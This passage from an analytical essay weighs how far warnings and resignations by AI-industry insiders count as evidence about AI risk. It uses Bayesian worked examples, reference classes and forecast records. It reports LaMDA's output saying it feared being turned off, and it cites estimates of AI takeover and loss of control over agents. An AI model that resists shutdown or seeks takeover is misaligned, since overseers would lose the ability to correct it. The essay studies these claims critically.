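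It surprised former insiders as well. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They then calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. If METR is right, Kokotajlo, whom sceptics usually accuse of exaggeration, underestimated the speed-up. A 4% forecast would then have a Brier score of about 0.92, much worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%.

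Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz thought the new forecast went too far and put the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below half (*Quickly, There's No Time*). The team has moved its dates later, then earlier, as evidence came in. Updating on evidence is good practice, but a forecaster who revises every few months will at some point have held a view close to the truth, so only forecasts with a fixed date should count towards a record.

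There are reasons for caution about calling the insiders vindicated. The range for the speed-up is wide, and if the true figure is 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, well within what Greenblatt expected. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it, but spending can pay for other things.

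The last reason is that outsiders cannot check the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said publishing the details would help rivals go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His reason is plausible, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business.

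Staff opinion is a poor substitute for the missing evidence. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company as a whole may not progress that much faster, because it can still be held up by experiments and limited computing power. AI could also fail at most long tasks, as Naam found, and still speed up research, perhaps because it can do thousands of short ones.

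### Claims that did not hold up

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's LaMDA chatbot system was sentient. Google had assigned him to check whether it produced discriminatory language. He published a conversation, edited together from several sessions, in which LaMDA's output included statements that it was a person and feared being turned off. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

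Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July. The company said its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his concerns and found a good deal of evidence against them. Google had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but most outside experts agreed with it, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts".

Lemoine had first-hand access to LaMDA, sincerely believed it was sentient, and lost his job over the claim. But LaMDA had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so it would probably produce sentences about fear and personhood whether or not it felt anything. Those sentences therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they are almost no evidence either way. There is no agreed test for sentience, so his claim is unsupported rather than refuted, but no insider should get credit for a belief that the evidence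 could not support.

Companies have also warned of harms that mostly did not occur. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released the model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented some harm, but the surge in fake news that OpenAI feared did not follow once anybody could download GPT-2.

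Company leaders have done badly with their boldest forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and judged only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, had predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* also rates as mostly false.

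The ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", which are probably less accurate than average. With only five results, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. Most of these predictions were boasts rather than warnings, but they still matter here because an insider who expects disaster by 2030 usually assumes the same rapid progress.

The scoring scheme used above for disputed warnings gives this record as of December 2026:

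| Claim | Made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used leavers' equity to silence them | 2024 | Fault confirmed |
| OpenAI could not keep out foreign spies | 2023 | Weakness confirmed, spying open |
| People could lose control of AI agents | 2024 | Event occurred on a small scale, no mechanism or date given |
| AI would keep to the *AI 2027* timetable | 2025 | Direction right, timing late for 2025 |
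| AI is greatly speeding up AI research | 2026 | Probably right, much of the evidence secret |
| LaMDA was sentient | 2022 | Unsupported |
| GPT-2 was too risky to release in full | 2019 | Not followed by the harm |
| AI could kill everyone | Various | Open |

The only claim that everyone now accepts was about what a company was doing at the time. The regulators' records are limited in the same way, mostly covering faults an inspector can look up.

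The claim about extinction counts for neither side, since even a safe decade would be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a catastrophe on the present course at about 70%, according to Sözcü. A quiet 2026 is also weak evidence against that figure, because he expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. His posts about leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight. In the most widely quoted line, he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

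IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports a claim about what the researcher's colleagues think, which other people could check. It quotes a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote. He added that today's models do not threaten extinction, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher there, endorsed the thread in a personal capacity.

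Coxon's report of what some senior people believe has held up, although two colleagues are a small sample and Hubinger gave a period of ten years where Coxon had said the end of the decade. Nolan considered the public support from serving staff the main difference from earlier resignations. That support confirms that the fear exists but doesn't show that it is justified. Hubinger and Marks work in the same company, read the same research and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had reached the same view separately.

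Coxon was more careful in interviews than in the sentence that made him famous. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what a company would do as the pressure grew. His warning was therefore a forecast about incentives rather than a report of misconduct, and an outsider who has studied the industry could make much the same forecast.

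He also told the Wall Street Journal that "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. The date makes this easier to check than most defectors' claims. But he said only that it could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't, and a probability would have been more useful.

Coxon's motives are easier to judge. He had been at Anthropic for four months and needed to stay for six before he owned any of its shares, so he gained nothing from making the company look powerful. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, presumably shares from his time at OpenAI. This makes deliberate hype unlikely, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

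### When the companies give the warning

Coxon is a defector in the sense used here, but he is no longer typical of the people giving warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In an essay on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company was by then called, supported him.

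Christiano is even less of a defector. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Speaking for himself, he said that if companies built AI as fast as they could, the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He thinks a takeover attempt could come as early as 2027.

In the Challenger case, engineers warned of the danger while managers offered reassurance. Managers at the AI companies now give some of the same warnings as the staff who leave, and the two groups disagree about what to do. Coxon described Anthropic this way, saying that people there understand the stakes but feel they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. A resignation still shows that the person feels strongly, but it no longer shows that the company was hiding a belief in the danger.

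A company's warning also raises questions about motive that a resignation does not. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would hurt its rivals. Others regard talk of extinction as advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Coxon had this view in mind when he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

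Critics can point to Anthropic's behaviour. METR found that the company was speeding up while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had quietly circulated. Under the draft, the government could have stopped a company from training a model only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans or incident reports.

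None of this shows that Amodei's fear is insincere. A company can honestly want everyone to slow down yet refuse to do it alone, because it expects a less careful competitor to take its place. The draft law is harder to reconcile with his warnings, because it would have weakened the restraints on every company at once. Sacrifices would be better evidence of sincerity than essays. In his second essay on the subject, Amodei describes what a law should contain and lists measures that Anthropic has already taken on its own, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

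The people who reject the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI companies, disagreed with the call to slow down. So did Trump, whose administration has encouraged the companies to regulate themselves.

Some insiders disagree on technical grounds. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, partly because he thinks the language models on which OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses will never reach human-level intelligence. He has first-hand knowledge of the technology and, like Kokotajlo and Coxon, gave up a senior post over a belief about AI, but the three cannot all be right about where it is heading.

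## How much weight a fair sample supports

First-hand knowledge and personal sacrifice cannot help an outsider choose between LeCun, Kokotajlo and Coxon. Knowing how often engineers in their position have been right would help, but someone would first have to collect past cases without favouring either side.

### Rules for choosing the cases

A risk is a fraction, with the cases of interest on top and all the cases underneath. Meng, in *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, points out that cherry-picking almost always changes the bottom number and pushes the fraction towards 0 or 1. Lists of famous whistleblowers push it towards 1, and lists of false alarms push it towards 0. Researchers studying engineers who defect could avoid both errors by following five rules:

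1. Find the cases without looking at how they ended, using resignation records, lists of witnesses at public hearings, or newspaper archives.
2. Fix a standard of expertise in advance, such as two years of technical work on the system in question.
3. Include only specific claims, which name a system and a harm and preferably a date or a probability.
4. Score every warning after the same waiting period.
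5. Leave the scoring to people who did not choose the cases.

The second rule would settle whether to include Charles Camarda, a heat shield expert who had retired and had little access to the evidence about Orion's. Either choice would be reasonable, as long as researchers made it before they knew whether the capsule had landed safely. The third rule would exclude most of the "Right to Warn" letter.

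Political scientists have followed some of these rules. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck surveyed Americans who had resigned from the executive branch during the twentieth century, including those who left quietly. They counted someone as a protester only if he had publicly criticised the government between six months before his resignation and two years after it. By that standard, 8.7% had protested. Weisband and Franck examined the protesters' later careers but not whether their objections were correct.

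Robert Shapiro (1976), reviewing the book for the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, complained that the time limit would misclassify Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without a public attack, privately helped to organise the opposition, and later led it to victory. Shapiro went too far in thinking that examples like this made the statistics worthless. Any fixed rule will misjudge a few people, but without one researchers can classify each person after deciding whether they admire him.

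*Who Testifies in Congress?* (Ban, Park and You, 2024) introduces a dataset with the names and organisations of 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018. Researchers could draw witnesses from it at random and keep the insiders who had warned of a specific danger. They would have to leave out hearings held after the accident in question, or the sample would include too many people whom Congress had invited because a disaster had proved them right.

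The scoring could also follow existing studies of forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts and test whether the method, time frame or subject affected their accuracy. An earlier study she worked on also assessed how much interpretation it took to extract something measurable from each forecast.

No published dataset seems to combine all five rules. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study of over 500 disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, that found more than thirty recurring reasons why people concealed information about risks. But a study that starts from disasters leaves out warnings about things that stayed safe. Beri and Baker started from known whistleblowers, as did AIWI. Allan Mazur's collection of health controversies came closer, but few of its warnings were from defectors.

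Researchers would need about 200 warnings with known outcomes to estimate a precision of around 15% to within five percentage points. They would also need a comparison group of similar projects from which nobody had defected, because they could not calculate the false alarm rate from warnings alone.

### The reference class problem

Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide which past cases an AI insider resembles. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to reach 80. The figures for smokers and for runners give different answers. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but the insurer may have no reliable statistics on marathon runners who smoke.

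Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects all the main theories of probability, although many philosophers had thought it affected only the one that defines probability as how often something happens within a group. Suppose, for example, that a probability is just a personal degree of belief. If the evidence places no limits on that belief, it is hard to see why anyone should rely on it when making a decision. If the evidence does limit it, we have to ask which evidence, and that brings back the problem of choosing a group.

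Hájek answered that every probability is relative to some description of the case. The man can, without contradiction, have one chance of reaching 80 as a smoker and another as a runner. But the insurer still has to set a price, and Hájek conceded that his answer does not identify which figure to use. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about doctors, who must decide which facts should constrain their beliefs about a patient.

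An AI insider who resigns belongs to several groups with very different records. One is everyone who reports wrongdoing. Beri and Baker note that in the 2024 fiscal year the US securities regulator received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Another is people who forecast new technology. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication.

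| Reference class | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four nuclear engineers who resigned in 1976 | Credit for foreseeing a disaster | 0% in 2010, 75% in 2012 |
| Allegations about US reactors, 2022 to 2024 | The regulator confirmed a concern | 19% |
| Tips to the US securities regulator, 2024 | An award | About 0.2% |
| Technology forecasts from 1967 | The innovation arrived by 2000 | Under 50% |
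| The same forecasts, computers and communication only | The innovation arrived by 2000 | About 80% |

These figures differ partly because they are based on different standards of success. An award requires a penalty as well as a correct tip, so the share of tips that were true is far higher than 0.2%. Kahn and Wiener were predicting inventions, not the harm those inventions would do, so the 80% is less encouraging for AI defectors than it looks. George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) found that Americans had predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than the technology itself.

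Reichenbach's advice does not help much here, because the narrowest suitable class is AI researchers who resigned because they expected a catastrophe, and none of their forecasts has been settled. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers some hope for people who make many predictions, since they can check their accuracy across many overlapping groups at once. But that would not settle the right probability for one individual, and there are too few AI defectors to use the method on them.

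Anyone who uses a historical rate should therefore choose the reference class before seeing its record, explain the choice, and try at least one other class. The class should match the type of claim being assessed, so the reactor allegations are a better guide to reports of misconduct than to forecasts.

### A worked calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of large technical projects hide a serious danger. An insider defects over safety in 30% of the dangerous projects and 2% of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 30/2, or 15.

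Out of 10,000 hypothetical projects, 100 are dangerous and 30 of those have a defector. The other 9,900 are safe, but 198 of them have a defector too. If all we know about a project is that an insider has defected, the chance that it is dangerous is 30 out of 228, or about 13%. That is thirteen times the 1% chance before the warning, but the warning is still probably a false alarm.

The result changes greatly if we vary only how often insiders defect from safe projects:

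| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 60 | 38% |
| 1% | 30 | 23% |
| 2% | 15 | 13% |
| 5% | 6 | 6% |
| 10% | 3 | 3% |
| 30% | 1 | 1% |

The famous whistleblowers are all among the 30 people who defected from dangerous projects. Historians who studied every dangerous project could work out how often insiders defected. Even if that rate were 100% instead of 30%, the chance that a project is dangerous when an insider defects would rise only from 13% to 34%. That chance can range from 1% to 75% depending on the false alarm rate, and the famous cases provide no information about the false alarm rate.

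The result also depends on the 1% starting figure. The same warning would raise a starting figure of 10% to 63%, and one of 0.1% to 1.5%. People who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how far a resignation should shift their views.

Choosing a starting figure for AI is difficult. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. A likelihood ratio of 15 would raise that to 44%, but nobody has measured the ratio for predictions of extinction. The researchers may also have based their answers partly on arguments that the defectors now repeat, in which case applying the ratio would count those arguments twice.

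The size of the company matters as well. Suppose each employee of a safe company has a 0.1% chance of defecting, and each employee of a dangerous one has a 1% chance. If each company has 1,000 employees who decide independently, at least one will defect in 63% of safe companies and nearly all dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of at least one defection is only about 1.6 in favor of danger. We would learn much more from how many people defected, since we should expect about one from a safe company and ten from a dangerous one.

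### Five colleagues who agree

Five resignations can still be much weaker evidence than they seem. If each had a likelihood ratio of 15, multiplying them would give a combined ratio of about 760,000, which would raise a 1% chance of danger to more than 99.9%.

That multiplication is valid only if the five people reached their decisions independently. Colleagues on the same team read the same test results and discuss them. If the results are misleading, they may mislead all five. In the extreme case, where everyone on the team resigns whenever one person does, the other four resignations add no evidence and the chance of danger stays at 13%.

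Most groups fall in between. Suppose that after the first resignation, each further colleague has an 80% chance of following if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't. Each extra resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or about 1.14. Four extra resignations raise the combined ratio from 15 to about 26, and the chance of danger from 13% to 21%.

OpenAI's safety researchers are one such group. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had greatly reduced the staff working on the safety of future, more capable AI. The magazine named eight people, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had left after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the joint leaders of one of the main safety teams, resigned in May. Many of them had worked closely together, and researchers often join a safety team because they already take the danger seriously. Not every departure was a warning, since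 Schulman said publicly that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving.

The same problem extends across companies. Beri and Baker call the AI industry relatively tight-knit and quote Aschenbrenner's description of a "weirdly-small circle" of researchers in San Francisco who also spend their weekends together. If a chip engineer who had never worried about AI resigned after seeing a result that nobody on the safety team had seen, that would add more evidence than another resignation from that circle.

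### What silence can show

Critics may ask why, if the danger is real, most employees stay and say nothing. Their silence is some evidence of safety, and it is stronger evidence the more readily they would speak up about a danger. With the invented figures above, the chance of danger in a project with no defector is 0.7%, slightly below the 1% starting figure. If insiders defected from 90% of dangerous projects instead of 30%, that chance would be 0.1%.

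People's readiness to protest seems to vary a great deal between workplaces. Weisband and Franck found that 53.8% of the British officials who resigned did so in public protest, compared with 8.7% in the United States. Only 3% of the American protesters ever regained a position as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of those who went quietly. In Britain, the protesters did slightly better than the quiet ones, at 45.2% against 41.7%. British officials may have spoken out more often because protest did less harm to their careers, although Shapiro doubted that the figures could show why anyone's career had gone well or badly. If that explanation is right, a British minister's silence is better evidence than an American official's that he had no strong objection.

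The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no concerns, because the company threatened to take away their equity if they criticised it. Current staff also have reasons to be careful. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a tool that used internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

Others stay because they hope to do some good. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) discusses "desk mitigators", officials who remain in a government they object to in order to limit the harm. Shapiro's example was Robert Bork, who opposed President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor but carried it out after two superiors had refused and left. Bork said he had feared that the Justice Department would be crippled if he resigned too. Similarly, Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers keep building partly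 because they fear "less responsible" competitors. He also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, so it would be a mistake to count everyone who stays as a vote of confidence.

An anonymous survey of all staff with relevant knowledge would be more useful than counting resignations. The employees' letter of July 2026 is a partial substitute. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to Nolan, but to interpret that number we would need to know how many read it and declined to sign.

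### Deciding whether to act

A warning that is probably mistaken can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose the loss would be $1 billion and the precaution would prevent half of it. Before anyone defected, when the probability was 1%, the precaution was worth up to $5 million. At 13%, after the defection, it is worth up to about $65 million. The defection therefore changes the decision only if the precaution costs between $5 million and about $65 million.

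An inquiry can be worthwhile even when the precaution is too expensive to buy without one. Suppose the precaution costs $100 million and makes sense only if the probability that the danger is real is above 20%. At 13%, the owners would not buy it. Now suppose investigators would detect a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time. The probability would rise to 55% if they reported a danger and fall to 3% if they did not. If the owners buy the precaution only after a report of danger, they avoid an average loss of $52.6 million and spend an average of $19.2 million on the precaution, so the inquiry is worth up to about $33 million.

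The inequality becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A precaution that halved the risk would then be worth $40 billion even if the chance of extinction were one in a million. Almost any warning, even a crank's, could pass that test if the person giving it claimed high enough stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger obtains someone's wallet by promising a huge reward.

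Anyone can claim that the stakes are enormous, whether or not it is true, and a warning that people would give just as often in a safe world does not change the probability of disaster. But that probability may already have been above one in a million, in which case the argument for a $40 billion precaution never depended on the warning.

Precautions can also do great harm of their own. Critics of a pause in AI development argue that it could delay medical advances or let a less careful rival take the lead. If there is a chance q that the precaution causes a further loss M, the test becomes

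p × e × L > C + q × M.

When M is also enormous, a large L no longer settles the question. We have to compare the two probabilities, so evidence matters again. A government that receives several warnings of extinction at once faces the same comparison, because it cannot pay for every precaution.

False alarms can also reduce people's willingness to respond. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) cites research on public warnings which found that the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms predicted how people responded, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is a reason to start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as an inspection, and to require better evidence before halting an industry.

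### Judging the claim instead of the messenger

A simpler approach is to examine the claim and its evidence and ignore who is making it. Under this approach, a resignation has no weight for or against the claim.

This is clearly right when outsiders have all the evidence the insider had and can understand it. Anyone who knows that seals were damaged on every cold shuttle flight and few warm ones learns almost nothing more from Boisjoly's opinion of the same data, and so doesn't need to know whether he was sincere.

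Some historical evidence supports this view. George Wise found that the accuracy of predictions about technology was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the specific field. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. These results are a good reason not to defer to AI insiders about what the technology will do to society. They have less bearing on an insider who reports a fault that the employer has hidden, because that person may know something that outsiders don't.

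Motives are hard to identify and a poor guide to the truth. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes, who left President Truman's cabinet, as disinterested because he was too old to run for president, but Shapiro pointed out that Truman himself thought Ickes wanted the presidency "in the worst way". Shapiro concluded that we should judge a resignation by its circumstances and the quality of the person's judgement, not treat it as admirable in itself. A bad motive also does not make a claim false. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a grudge, yet the sample consists of people whose reports succeeded.

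Outsiders can judge an insider's claim when the insider produces a document, a company publishes a repeatable experiment, or an inspector can look at the part in question. Sometimes they can judge it without following the technical argument. The book *Warnings* blamed the regulator's failure to catch Bernie Madoff partly on the complexity of the case against him. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor, replied that officials could simply have noticed how many experts disbelieved Madoff, and that those experts could then have suggested simple ways to catch him lying.

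Checking the evidence behind a warning is much harder when it is secret, takes years of training to interpret, or has to be checked in too little time. Nobody could have repeated Thiokol's tests the night before the Challenger launch. In such cases, someone who ignores the insider is left with the company's account, which also has to be taken on trust. It is then reasonable to ask what each side has seen, what each stands to gain, and how accurate each side's past predictions were.

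Independent reviewers can help, as METR did when it examined Anthropic's records. The public still has to trust METR because much of the evidence is secret, but METR saw that evidence itself and did not have to rely on the word of Anthropic's managers or the people who had resigned.

The view that it shouldn't matter who gives a warning therefore works best for forecasts like Coxon's, which depend largely on reasoning about incentives. His experience counts for more when he describes what his colleagues said in private.
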